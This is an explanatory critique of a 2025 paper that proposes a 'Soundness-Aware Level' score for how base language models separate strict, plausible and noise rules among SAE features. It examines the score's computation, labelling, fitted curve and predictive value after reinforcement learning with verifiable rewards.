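# Whether pre-trained language models distinguish sound from unsound knowledge, and whether reasoning ability comes from that

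## The claim and the terms it needs

Developers build large language models in stages. In pre-training, they train a neural network on a very large body of text, adjusting its weights until it predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) well. The result is a *base model*, which only continues text. Given a maths question, a base model may write an answer or three more questions in the same style, because real documents contain both kinds of continuation.

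Further training then shapes the base model for use. For mathematics and programming, a standard method is now reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the final answer, and training makes the attempts that passed more likely. The arithmetic game Countdown gives a simple case. The player gets the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 and has to reach 32, and (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 does it. A checker can confirm this without looking at how the model got there. In the usual formulation, which *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets out, the reward R(o, y) is 1 if the answer in the output o matches the reference answer y, and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the weights θ to maximise the expected reward:

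$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(q,y)\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid q)}\,[R(o,y)]$$

Here q is a question from the training set D, and π_θ(·|q) is the model's probability distribution over outputs for that question.

RLVR turns some base models into good reasoners and leaves others weak. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) put two base models of about three billion parameters, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, through identical training on Countdown. Both started with similarly low scores, but Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%. *Knowledge-to-Verification* (2026) labels the same Llama model "RL-unfriendly", and *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) describes RLVR as highly sensitive to the base model in practice. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and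 colleagues (2025) trained ten base models with the same hyperparameters and saw quite different patterns of development. The training was not strictly identical, because they gave some models simpler prompts and matched the difficulty of the problems to what each model could handle.

### The proposed answer

Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Soundness-Aware Level*, look for the difference between sound and unsound knowledge inside the base model, before any reinforcement learning. They study seven open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Their argument, with one missing step added, is as follows.

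1. Pre-training text mixes sound knowledge, for instance from textbooks, with unsound knowledge, for instance from low-quality websites.
2. Some base models come out of pre-training with internals that treat sound and unsound rules differently. In other base models the two get much the same treatment.
3. RLVR rewards only final answers, so it has to work on whatever the base model already produces.
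4. Base models with the separation therefore end up as better reasoners after RLVR.
5. So a model's reasoning potential originates in pre-training.

The argument needs a claim about RLVR that Wu and colleagues never state, but other work supplies its parts. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) write the reward for a checked answer as zero at every token except the last, so it doesn't distinguish good intermediate steps from bad ones. A response can reach the right answer through flawed reasoning and still receive the full reward. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) discusses this problem at length. Gandhi and colleagues also say that reinforcement learning can only amplify behaviours that appear in successful attempts. If every attempt at a problem fails, they all score 0, so the reward doesn't favour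 any of them over the others.

Together, these points give the argument a mechanism. If a base model already gives reliable steps a high probability and spurious ones a low probability, its successful attempts will consist mostly of reliable steps, and rewarding those attempts will reinforce reliable steps. If the model gives both kinds of step similar probability, more of its successes will be lucky, and the same reward will also reinforce spurious steps. This explanation is reasonable, but it is a reconstruction that Wu and colleagues did not test.

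The phrase "work on whatever the base model already produces" has a weak and a strong reading. The weak reading is only that RLVR starts from the base model's own attempts, which follows from the procedure. The strong reading is that RLVR never adds an ability and only makes the better answers already within reach more likely. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, call this view *sharpening* and describe it as the leading explanation, while *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) leaves open what RLVR adds. The conclusion about pre-training needs something close to the strong reading, because if RLVR could itself build the separation over a long enough run, a base model that lacked it would start behind but could catch up.

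Wu and colleagues use "reasoning potential" to mean how well a model does after RLVR, and their score is meant to predict that final accuracy. Potential therefore differs from how well the base model does before RLVR. *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?* (2026) makes the same distinction when it judges a starting point by the ceiling it allows after RLVR and not by its immediate score. Potential also differs from improvement, because a model that triples a very low score may still finish below one that starts high and gains little.

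### Terms for looking inside a model

To predict the next token, a language model passes its input through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, and these lists are the model's *hidden activations*. Qwen-2.5-7B has 28 layers, so it produces 28 such lists for a single "4" in a prompt. The lists contain whatever the model computes about the "4", but a person can seldom say what an individual number means.

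Researchers commonly interpret activations in two ways. One is to look for *features*, patterns in the activations that can be given a description, such as "square root sign". They usually do this with a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small separate network trained to represent each set of activations with a few features from a very large set, then reconstruct the original activations from those few. Because it can use only a few features at a time, the SAE tends to learn patterns that recur across many texts. For the input √4, a good SAE might activate one feature for the root sign and another for the digit.

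Wu and colleagues build their rules from such features. A rule has the form "if these features are active, that one becomes active too". In their example, the features for "√" and "4" lead to the feature for "2". They estimate how probable each rule is in a given model and have another language model label it as strict, plausible or noise. The Soundness-Aware Level (SAL) then measures how far apart the probabilities of the three groups are.

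One can instead choose a property first and check whether the activations carry information about it. The simplest tool for this is a *linear probe*. For example, a researcher could take a thousand worked solutions, plant a mistake in half of them, and record the activations h that the model produces on each. The researcher would then fit weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b is high for solutions with a mistake and low for the rest. If the probe also works on solutions not used in the fitting, the activations contain information about the mistakes, or at least about something that goes along with them. Bangera and Gupta use probes for planted errors in this way. *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) trains a classifier on hidden states to predict whether a given fact is necessary for settling a hypothesis or redundant.

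The usual measure of a probe is its *AUROC*, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose flawed solutions are the positive cases, and a probe scores two of them 0.9 and 0.4 and two correct solutions 0.6 and 0.2. The flawed solution scores higher in three of the four possible flawed-correct pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

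*Pass@k* is calculated from a model's outputs, not its activations, and is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model gets a problem right in one attempt out of ten, that problem has a 10% chance of counting as solved at k = 1 and about an 88% chance at k = 20, assuming the attempts are independent. Pass@k at small k therefore reflects what the model usually does, while at large k it gives some indication of what the model can produce at all. Much of the argument over sharpening depends on the difference between the two.

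### Valid, sound, true and plausible

The course notes *Philosophy 112* contain an argument that separates these words well:

> Some ducks are birds.
> No birds are mammals.
> Therefore, no ducks are mammals.

All three statements are *true*, but the argument is still bad. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines an argument as *valid* only if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. This argument is invalid because its premises allow for other ducks that are not birds to be mammals.

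Replacing "some" with "all" makes the argument valid. Its premises are also true, so it is *sound*. Replacing ducks with bats gives "all bats are birds, no birds are mammals, therefore no bats are mammals." This argument is still valid, because its conclusion would have to be true if its premises were, but it is unsound, because bats are not birds.

*Plausible* means believable to someone with ordinary knowledge. "No ducks are mammals" is plausible whatever premises precede it, so the faulty version is easy to accept. To test whether a model tracks validity, an experimenter therefore has to use valid arguments with implausible conclusions or invalid arguments with plausible ones. Plausibility also differs from truth. Some mammals lay eggs, for example, but many people would doubt it.

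Wu and colleagues use "sound" more loosely than a logician would, applying it to rules between features rather than to arguments. They ask the labelling model whether one pattern can suggest that another will occur later in solving a maths problem. "Strict" rules are meant to capture logical or causal relations such as theorems, "plausible" rules are heuristics that help but don't always hold, and the rest are noise. One rule labelled "strict" leads from an equivalence sign and a variable *a* to an algebraic equation that ends in a number. This is a dependable regularity of mathematical writing but not a proof, and Wu and colleagues grant that even their strictest rules are not formal theorems. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (2025), by contrast, uses "hard soundness", which requires that the earlier claims in a chain of reasoning entail every later one.

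The argument also uses "unsound" in two senses. It begins with unreliable sources, such as a website with a wrong formula, but the rules it labels as noise link unrelated patterns. One of them leads from the symbols that mark typeset mathematics to the phrase "According to the problem", which is irrelevant but not false. A model could separate related from unrelated patterns very well and still give the website's wrong formula as much weight as the right one from a textbook. So even a perfect SAL would not establish what the opening premise suggests, that a model separates good information from bad.

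### Four claims that need different evidence

In their abstract, Wu and colleagues tie a model's reasoning potential to an "intrinsic, pre-trained ability" to tell sound knowledge from unsound. That sentence can be read as making at least four claims, and a reader can accept some and reject others.

The most modest version of the claim is that the distinction can be *read from the activations*. A probe or a feature analysis can support this if it works on fresh examples and the researcher has ruled out surface cues. If the flawed solutions in a test set are longer, or favour certain words, a classifier can separate them without picking up anything about soundness. Even a result that meets both conditions does not show whether the model uses the information when it produces an answer. It also does not explain by itself why some base models do better than others, since they might all carry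 the distinction equally.

The distinction bears on the puzzle only if it correlates with later performance. Testing this requires measuring the separation in several base models, putting them all through comparable RLVR, and checking whether the ranking by separation matches the ranking by final performance. The evidence is much stronger if it covers many models and if the relationship also predicts results for models that weren't used to fit it. The separation also has to predict performance better than the base model's ordinary test score does. Otherwise, it may only be an indirect way of identifying models that were already good at maths.

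The claim that the separation *causes* the performance is stronger. Pre-training on more and better mathematical text might produce both a cleaner separation and a better reasoner, without either affecting the other. Telling these possibilities apart requires an intervention in which researchers strengthen or weaken the separation in one base model, change nothing else, run the same RLVR and compare the results. Wu and colleagues say they did no such experiment. Gandhi and colleagues did one for a different possible cause, visible habits such as checking a result or abandoning a failed approach. They trained base models on examples of these habits before reinforcement learning, and included control conditions in which empty or placeholder text replaced the reasoning.

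The remaining claim is that the separation *arose in pre-training*. Anything measured in a base model was there before RLVR, but a measurement of the finished base model cannot show which part of pre-training was responsible, or whether the text mattered more than the model's size or design. Better evidence would come from following the separation through checkpoints saved during pre-training, or from changing the pre-training text and seeing whether the separation changes. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to such checkpoints, and Gandhi and colleagues continued pre-training a Llama model on mathematical text filtered for reasoning habits.

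What "pre-training" covers also differs between model families. Zeng and colleagues point out that the Qwen2.5 models were pre-trained on a great deal of synthetic data and already follow instructions and reflect on their answers as base models. Some of what other developers add later may therefore already be in a Qwen base model, so differences between Qwen and Llama may partly reflect where the two companies draw the line between stages. A stronger form of the claim about origin is that later training cannot make up for what pre-training left out. To test this, one would take a base model that responds poorly to RLVR, briefly train it in some other way, and run RLVR again.

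## How the soundness score is computed

The Soundness-Aware Level (SAL) is a single number for each base model. To calculate it, Wu and colleagues have the model write solutions to maths questions, extract features from its activations on that text, count how often the features occur together, and compare the resulting probabilities across the strict, plausible and noise rules. The meaning of the score depends mostly on the counting step, but the paper's description of that step does not match its printed procedure.

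### From written solutions to features

Wu and colleagues first have each of the seven models write its own solutions to 128,000 maths questions, then study each model on its own writing. This shows how each model normally behaves, but two models can get different scores because they write differently. For example, base models often repeat themselves or carry on past the answer, and a model that does this a lot will produce text with different regularities from one that stops after a clean solution.

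They then train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for each model. An ordinary SAE works on one layer. Theirs is a cross-layer SAE, also called a crosscoder, which has one set of 32,768 features for eight layers spread about evenly through the model. In Qwen-2.5-7B they take the activations every four layers. At layer l, the SAE converts the activations x into feature strengths h, then rebuilds the activations from the features at that layer and at the monitored layers below it:

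$$h^{l} = \mathrm{ReLU}(x^{l}E^{l}), \qquad \hat{x}^{l} = \sum_{l'=1}^{l} h^{l'} D^{l\top}$$

E and D are weights that the SAE learns, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Because the sum includes lower layers, the SAE can represent the root sign in √4 at the layer where it first appears and reuse that representation in higher layers. Training reduces the squared difference between the real and rebuilt activations, with a penalty for each feature in use. The trained SAEs use about 20 features per token on average.

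The SAEs reconstruct the activations poorly. Wu and colleagues report a normalised error of about 0.65 to 0.80. On the usual definition, 0 is a perfect reconstruction and 1 is the error from guessing the average activation every time, so the features account for roughly 20 to 35% of the variation in the activations. The method cannot show whether the rest matters for soundness. A model could separate good rules from bad ones entirely within the missing part and still get a low SAL, so a low score is weak evidence that a model lacks the separation. The paper gives the error only as a range across models, so readers cannot check whether the low-scoring models also had the least faithful SAEs.

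At this stage, a feature is only a numbered entry in a list. To give it a meaning, Wu and colleagues collect the 15 passages that activate it most strongly and have DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, summarise in one sentence what they share. DeepSeek-R1 then checks the summary against the 30 passages that activate the feature most strongly. It grades the summary "Yes" if at least 85% of them fit, "Probably" for at least 65% and "Maybe" for at least 40%. Features graded "Maybe" or better go on to the next step.

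This threshold is lenient, since a feature can pass even if most of its strongest passages don't match its description. Most features of Qwen-2.5-7B did better than the minimum. Among those that fired often enough to judge, 68% got a "Yes", 19% a "Probably" and 9% a "Maybe". The share that passed ranges from 76% for Mistral to 96% for Qwen-2.5-7B. Llama-3.1-8B reached 95%, so its low SAL doesn't come from a shortage of features that DeepSeek-R1 could describe.

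### How a rule gets its probability

Wu and colleagues do the counting on a smaller set of 3,267 problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, again with each model's own solutions. They sampled 100 problems at each difficulty level in each of seven subject categories to cover many kinds of mathematics. A rule has one or two features as premises and another feature as its conclusion. Longer rules would have taken too much computation, because 32,768 features already allow about 5.8 trillion combinations of three.

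The estimated probability of a one-premise rule "p implies q" is a smoothed fraction. With a smoothing constant of 1, it is

$$\hat{p}(q \mid p) = \frac{n_{p \to q} + 1}{n_p + 2}$$

where n_p is the number of texts in which p fires and n_{p→q} is the number of those texts that count in favour of the rule. The smoothing keeps a rule from getting a probability of exactly 0 or 1 on a handful of texts. What the fraction means depends on when a text counts in favour of the rule.

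According to the appendix, a text counts if p is active in more layers than q. The reason seems to be that a feature appearing in an early layer has more layers left to be active in, so the feature active in fewer layers probably appeared later. Since information passes only from lower layers to higher ones, the layer counts would then roughly indicate which feature could have contributed to the other.

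Algorithm 1 in the appendix instead counts the tokens on which a feature fires. It adds up the feature's activations across the layers at each token, so the information about individual layers is lost, and then counts the tokens where the total exceeds a threshold. Algorithm 2 uses these counts to compare two features. A text counts in favour of "p implies q" if both features fire in it and q fires on fewer tokens than p, regardless of the depth at which either feature appears.

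The paper is also inconsistent about whether the conclusion has to fire. Algorithm 2 requires it, but Equation 2 in the main text and the description in the appendix do not. Taken literally, the description would let a feature that never fires in a text count as the conclusion of every feature that does, because zero is lower than any positive count. Algorithm 2 is therefore the more sensible version and probably closer to what Wu and colleagues ran. However, the algorithm as printed never records the number of texts in which both premises of a two-premise rule fire. That number is needed to compute the fraction for such rules, which include all four of the paper's examples.

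These could be mistakes in describing a procedure that was correct in the code. Checking the code would settle this, and Wu and colleagues promise to release it once the paper is accepted. The paper is best treated as a preprint, as its listing describes it. Its first version has the header of the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), but the header isn't evidence that the paper was accepted, because that version dates from 17 October 2025 and ICLR's *Call for Papers* gives 25 January 2026 as the date for final decisions.

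For example, suppose Algorithm 2 is used to estimate the soundness of "p implies q", where p is the pattern "solve for x" and q is the pattern "divide both sides". Pattern p fires in 10 texts. In six of them, q also fires, on fewer tokens than p. In another two, q fires on more tokens than p, and in the last two it doesn't fire. Only the first six count in favour of "p implies q", so the estimate is (6 + 1) / (10 + 2) = 7/12, or about 0.58.

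The same texts also give an estimate for the reverse rule, "q implies p". If q fires nowhere else, it fires in eight texts, and p fires on fewer tokens than q in two of them, so the estimate is (2 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 0.30. The difference between 0.58 and 0.30 comes from how many texts contain each pattern and which pattern takes up more tokens within a text. The order of the patterns doesn't affect either estimate, so both would stay the same if every solution had "divide both sides" in its opening line and "solve for x" in its last.

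So the estimate combines whether the features occur together in a text with which of them occurs more. It doesn't capture the order of the reasoning. It also doesn't show that the model used p to arrive at q, since two features can occur together just because maths solutions tend to contain both.

### The example rules

Wu and colleagues print four rules from Qwen-2.5-7B, with descriptions and labels by DeepSeek-R1.

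| Premises | Conclusion | Label | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sign ≡; the variable *a* | An algebraic equation that ends in a numerical result | Strict | 0.977 |
| A step that solves for or calculates something; the word "which" in an explanation | "divide both sides" | Plausible | 0.896 |
| The word "formula"; an algebraic expression with addition | A numerical value or an equation, followed by a full stop | Plausible | 0.846 |
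| The start of a typeset expression; the dollar sign that opens or closes one | "According to the problem" | No (noise) | 0.285 |

The probabilities are in the order one would hope for. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has organised its knowledge by reliability.

A simpler explanation for the table, though, is that some conclusions are common and others are rare. A premise such as a dollar sign in typeset mathematics might fire on many tokens in every one of 100 solutions. If one conclusion fires once in each of 95 of those solutions, its estimate is 96/102, or 0.94. If another fires once in each of only 28, its estimate is 29/102, or 0.28. Neither estimate shows whether the conclusion is connected to the premise, because the premise is present in every solution.

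The strict rule in the table concludes with an equation that ends in a number, and most solutions to maths problems contain one. The noise rule concludes with a stock phrase that many writers never use. Quite possibly, 0.977 and 0.285 mostly reflect how common each conclusion is, which the estimate doesn't correct for. The usual correction is to compare each rule's probability with how often its conclusion occurs overall. If "divide both sides" occurs in 90% of solutions that contain the premises, the premises are informative about it when it occurs in 40% of all solutions, but almost uninformative when it occurs in 90% of them.

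None of the premises or conclusions in the table is a statement that could be true or false. The feature for "formula" would presumably fire on both correct and incorrect formulas for the area of a circle, and a rule built on it would get the same label either way.

### How the labels are assigned

DeepSeek-R1 assigns the labels using only the feature descriptions of the premises and the conclusion, without access to the solutions in which the features fired. For rules with one premise, it judges whether the premise "in the front" can point toward the conclusion occurring later in a solution. The labels are compared with probabilities that ignore order, so a rule might deserve the label "strict" in the direction DeepSeek-R1 considered even if its probability comes mostly from texts where the two patterns occur in reverse order.

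Errors can also build up, because DeepSeek-R1 writes the descriptions, checks them and labels the rules. A two-premise rule depends on three descriptions. If one of them is misleading, DeepSeek-R1 will label a rule that doesn't match what the features do.

Wu and colleagues checked DeepSeek-R1's labels on a small sample. One of them labelled 60 rules by hand, 30 from Qwen-2.5-1.5B and 30 from Qwen-2.5-7B, and the agreement with DeepSeek-R1 was 0.566. If that is a simple proportion, the two agreed on 34 of the 60 rules, while guessing evenly among the three labels would produce agreement on about 20. They report that DeepSeek-R1 was relatively good at telling plausible rules from noise but had limited ability to identify strict ones.

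That weakness matters because the paper's main finding is about the contrast between strict rules and noise. The check also can't show what caused the disagreement. A second human labeller might have disagreed with the first just as often, which would suggest that the three categories are too vague to apply consistently.

### From three histograms to one score

Once every rule has a probability and a label, Wu and colleagues sort the probabilities into three histograms, one for each label. SAL is the *Jensen-Shannon divergence* of the three, a standard measure of how different a set of distributions is. It uses *entropy*, which measures how spread out a distribution is. For a histogram with shares p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

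$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

With S, P and N for the strict, plausible and noise histograms, and equal weight on each, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{JSD} = H\!\left(\frac{S+P+N}{3}\right) - \frac{H(S)+H(P)+H(N)}{3}$$

The divergence is 0 when all three histograms are the same, because averaging them changes nothing, and it reaches its maximum of log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits, when no two of them overlap.

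Suppose there are only two bins, "low probability" and "high probability". If 10% of strict rules fall in the low bin and 90% in the high bin, S = (0.1, 0.9). Plausible rules split evenly, so P = (0.5, 0.5), and noise rules have the reverse of the strict split, so N = (0.9, 0.1). The average of the three distributions is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 1 bit. The entropies of S, P and N are 0.469, 1 and 0.469 bits, and their mean is 0.646. The divergence is the difference, 1 − 0.646 = 0.354 bits.

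Suppose the labels "strict" and "noise" were swapped. The model would then give most noise rules a high probability and most strict rules a low one, the worst possible arrangement for a reasoner. The score would still be 0.354, because the formula adds up the same three histograms in a different order. SAL measures how far apart the groups are, but not whether sound rules get the higher probabilities, so one has to check the histograms for that. In Qwen-2.5-7B the order is right, with strict rules clustered above 0.8, plausible rules spread over a broad middle range, and noise rules concentrated at low probabilities. It would be easy to make a score that also reflects the order. For example, the AUROC between strict and noise rules would fall below 0.5 for a model that tended to rank noise rules above strict ones.

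The divergence also does not measure how far apart the groups of rules are. With bins 0.1 wide, a model would get the maximum score if its strict rules all lay between 0.9 and 1, its plausible rules between 0.8 and 0.9, and its noise rules between 0.7 and 0.8. It would get the same score if the noise rules all lay below 0.1. Wider bins would merge some of these groups and lower the score, so the score depends on the number of bins, which Wu and colleagues do not state. They also leave out the number of rules that DeepSeek-R1 labelled and the threshold above which a feature counts as firing. The number of rules matters because three small groups drawn from the same distribution would, by chance, have somewhat different histograms and hence a SAL above zero.

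The score is 0.201 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.058 for Llama-3.1-8B, about 13% and 4% of the maximum, so the three histograms overlap heavily even in the stronger model. In Llama, most rules have a high probability whatever their label. Wu and colleagues interpret this to mean that the model treats most co-occurrences as equally reliable. The probabilities could also be high because Llama's solutions resemble one another closely, or because the SAE trained on Llama found features that fire in most texts. Either would make most pairs of features occur together most of the time.

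The paper also gives a second Qwen score of about 0.16, in a comparison of four model families at around seven billion parameters. DeepSeek-Math scores about 0.11, and Mistral and Llama both score about 0.06. The paper does not explain why Qwen scores 0.16 here and 0.201 elsewhere. The difference does not change the order of the models, but it is a fifth of the larger figure, which is a lot for a quantity that Wu and colleagues later fit with a precise curve against accuracy after reinforcement learning. Model size matters as much as family. Within the Qwen family, the score rises from about 0.06 at 0.5 billion parameters to about 0.22 at 14 billion, so the smallest Qwen model scores about the same as a Llama model sixteen times its size.

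The two-bin example also shows how much the labels matter. Suppose the labelling model gets 60% of the rules right and labels the other 40% at random. Each group's histogram is then a mixture of 60% its proper histogram and 40% the overall average. The strict histogram changes from (0.1, 0.9) to (0.26, 0.74), the noise histogram changes to match, and the divergence drops from 0.354 to about 0.12. The score falls by a factor of three even though the underlying probabilities are the same. For comparison, the scores for Qwen and Llama differ by a factor of about three and a half.

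This doesn't show that bad labels caused the gap. If DeepSeek-R1 makes mistakes at the same rate for every model, the mistakes lower all the scores and the comparison is still valid. But the hand-labelled rules came only from Qwen models, so DeepSeek-R1's error rate for Llama and Mistral is unmeasured. Thirty rules from each would have been a more useful check than a second set from Qwen.

### How much the features can support

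All of this assumes that the features correspond to something the models learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption by comparing SAEs trained on ordinary models with SAEs trained on copies that had learned nothing, because their weights had been replaced by random numbers. The models came from Pythia, a family of open models, and had between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. A larger language model described a sample of 100 features from each SAE, and the researchers tested whether it could use a description to recognise the tokens on which the feature fired.

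In many settings the descriptions worked about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. In Pythia-6.9b, the largest model Heap and colleagues tested, the scores for random and trained networks overlapped. The smallest models showed a clearer difference. As a control, Heap and colleagues also fed the trained model random noise in place of consistent token representations, and the scores fell close to chance.

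A random network still receives the same input every time a given token occurs, and some of that regularity remains after a pass through random weights. An SAE can find it and a language model can describe it. Heap and colleagues suggest this as one possible mechanism. Another is that random networks add structure of the same kind themselves. However, they found that features in random networks tended to fire on one token or a few specific ones, while features in trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in the later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features.

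The high share of describable features in SAL is therefore no evidence that the features reflect what a model has learned. The example rules add to this concern because several of their features are single signs or words (≡, the dollar sign, "which", "formula"). An SAE might well find these in an untrained network given the same solutions. Their co-occurrence counts would then describe the solutions, and any text-processing program could produce similar counts without examining a model's internals.

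Two comparisons would help show whether the score depends on the model or on the text it reads. One is to run a network with random weights over the solutions that Qwen-2.5-7B wrote and compute SAL from its activations. A result near 0.2 would suggest that the score mostly reflects what Qwen writes, and a result near 0 would suggest that the trained weights matter. The other is to run Llama over Qwen's solutions and Qwen over Llama's, to see whether the score depends on which model reads the solutions or which one wrote them. Wu and colleagues report neither comparison. If the score depends on the writing, it would no longer be evidence of a separation inside the model, but it could still help predict which base models respond well to training, since good solutions may be a sign of a good starting point.

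Even a feature that comes from training may have no role in producing the output. In a small test of an SAE in practical use, Bal (2026), *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, found that 14% of the tested features were causally inert, meaning they had no effect on the model's behavior. A handful of features were also the closest match for dozens of unrelated concepts, so a one-sentence description of a feature can be misleading.

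The direct way to test a rule is to intervene on it. In the example from the start of the paper, a researcher would suppress the feature for "√" while the model reads √4 and see whether the feature for "2" weakens. If it does, the model uses the premise to reach the conclusion; if not, the two features only occur together. Wu and colleagues describe their result as a predictive correlation and leave such experiments to future work. There are trillions of combinations, too many to test, but a few hundred of the rules that DeepSeek-R1 has already labelled would be enough to find out whether a high estimated probability goes with a strong causal effect, and whether that holds more for strict rules than for noise.

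## Whether the score predicts results after reinforcement learning

Wu and colleagues tested SAL on seven base models: Qwen-2.5 with 0.5, 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, Mistral-7B-v0.1, Llama-3.1-8B, and the specialised maths model DeepSeek-Math-7B. They compared each model's SAL with the accuracy that Zeng and colleagues had published for it after RLVR, and did no reinforcement learning themselves. Models with higher SAL almost always had higher accuracy after RLVR, but scores on an ordinary maths test taken before RLVR predict that accuracy slightly better.

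### The training behind the accuracies

Zeng and colleagues trained all seven models in much the same way, using about 8,000 problems per model and sampling eight attempts at each problem, but they chose the problems and the prompt to suit each model. The "easy" problems came from GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, and from the lowest of the five difficulty levels of MATH. The "medium" problems came from MATH levels 1 to 4, and the "hard" ones from levels 3 to 5. The simple prompt asked only for step-by-step reasoning, while the other also asked for the final answer in a box.

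| Model | Training problems | Prompt | MATH500 before RLVR (%) | Five-test average after (%) | Six-test average after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | Easy | Simple | 4.2 | 7.3 | 18.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Easy | Simple | 13.6 | 10.6 | 22.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | Medium | Simple | 15.8 | 15.2 | 20.9 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | Easy | Boxed | 19.4 | 19.3 | 29.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Hard | Simple | 29.6 | 28.4 | 36.1 |
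| Qwen-2.5-7B | Hard | Boxed | 64.6 | 47.9 | 55.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | Hard | Boxed | 65.4 | 49.3 | 56.8 |

Zeng and colleagues report the six-test average, which covers GSM8K, MATH500 (500 held-out MATH problems), Minerva Math, OlympiadBench and two sets of competition problems, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. The five-test average leaves out GSM8K.

The three most accurate models all trained on hard problems, so some of their lead could come from the training data. Zeng and colleagues checked this for two models by training each one separately on all three problem sets. Mistral got worse as the problems got harder, because it seldom earned a reward on the hard ones. Qwen-2.5-7B did best on the hard set and worst on the easy one. The gap between the two models would therefore have been wider if both had trained on hard problems and narrower if both had trained on easy ones. If all seven models had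 trained on the same problems, their order might well have stayed the same, but their exact accuracies would have changed, and a fitted curve depends on those accuracies.

The choice of training problems probably also affected the GSM8K results. Mistral was trained on GSM8K problems during reinforcement learning and scored 75.0% on that test, slightly above the 74.4% of Qwen-2.5-1.5B, whose reinforcement learning did not include them. On MATH500, Mistral scored only 15.8%, while the Qwen model scored 59.0%.

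Mistral's low result may also be a poor measure of its potential. Zeng and colleagues found that its responses during training often reached the length limit and consisted of incoherent text in several languages. A more stable run might have produced a higher result.

### The fitted curve

Wu and colleagues summarise the relationship with a curve, where ε is the error rate after RLVR and s is SAL:

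$$\varepsilon = \exp(-4.246 \cdot s^{1.090})$$

The form comes by analogy from large deviation theory, a branch of probability in which the chance of a rare event can fall exponentially as two distributions move apart. The paper gives no argument connecting histograms of rule probabilities to wrong answers on a maths test.

The curve also assumes that a model with a SAL of 0 gets every answer wrong and that a model with the maximum SAL, about 1.585, gets every answer right. The measured scores all lie between about 0.06 and 0.22, in the bottom seventh of that range, so the upper end of the curve is based only on the second assumption. That assumption is also odd, because SAL does not depend on which rules get the higher probabilities.

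For Llama, with a SAL of 0.058, the formula gives an error of exp(−0.191), or 0.83, and so a predicted accuracy of about 17%, compared with an actual six-test average of 22.0%. For Qwen-2.5-7B, a SAL of 0.201 gives about 52%, compared with an actual 55.2%. These predictions are reasonable, but the paper elsewhere reports a SAL of about 0.16 for the same Qwen model, which would give 44%, 11 points too low.

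The reported fit has an R² of 0.985, meaning that the curve accounts for 98.5% of the variation in the outcomes. On the usual definition of R², the squared errors over the seven six-test averages would then total about 23. But the squared errors for Llama and Qwen-2.5-7B alone total about 30, so the reported R² can't describe those seven averages if the fit used the two models' published scores.

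One possible explanation is that the calculation included the assumed end points. The curve passes almost exactly through both, and their accuracies of 0% and 100% add a lot of variation, so including them raises R². If so, the R² for the seven real models alone would be about 0.93.

Wu and colleagues also left out each model in turn, fitted the curve to the rest, and predicted the omitted model's result, which gave an R² of 0.872. If that figure covers only the seven models, the typical error is about 5 percentage points. That is accurate enough to distinguish Llama from Qwen-2.5-7B, but not from Mistral.

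Even this test is fairly easy, because four of the seven models are from the Qwen family. When Qwen-2.5-7B is left out, a smaller and a larger Qwen model still constrain the curve on either side of it. Fitting the curve without any Qwen models and then predicting all four would be a much harder test.

The data also can't show that the relationship is exponential. Between the lowest and highest measured scores, the curve stays within about 2.5 points of a straight line, a smaller difference than the curve's typical error. The results from the seven models support the claim that accuracy tends to rise with SAL, but they can't establish "a precise empirical law", as the abstract describes it.

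### Simpler predictors do as well

To compare SAL with other predictors, Wu and colleagues use the Spearman rank correlation, which looks only at the order of the models. If d is the difference between a model's places in two rankings of n models, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The alternatives are accuracy before RLVR on two benchmarks, and counts of four reasoning behaviours: checking a result (verification), dividing a problem into parts (subgoals), abandoning a failed approach (backtracking), and working back from the goal (backward chaining).

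| Predictor | AMC 2023 (%) | Minerva Math (%) | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 accuracy before RLVR | 92.86 | 96.43 | 100.00 |
| SAL | 89.29 | 92.86 | 96.43 |
| GSM8K accuracy before RLVR | 85.71 | 75.00 | 85.71 |
| Verification | 96.43 | 75.00 | 85.71 |
| Subgoals | 89.29 | 67.86 | 78.57 |
| Backtracking | 85.71 | 50.00 | 67.86 |
| Backward chaining | 3.60 | 9.01 | 5.41 |

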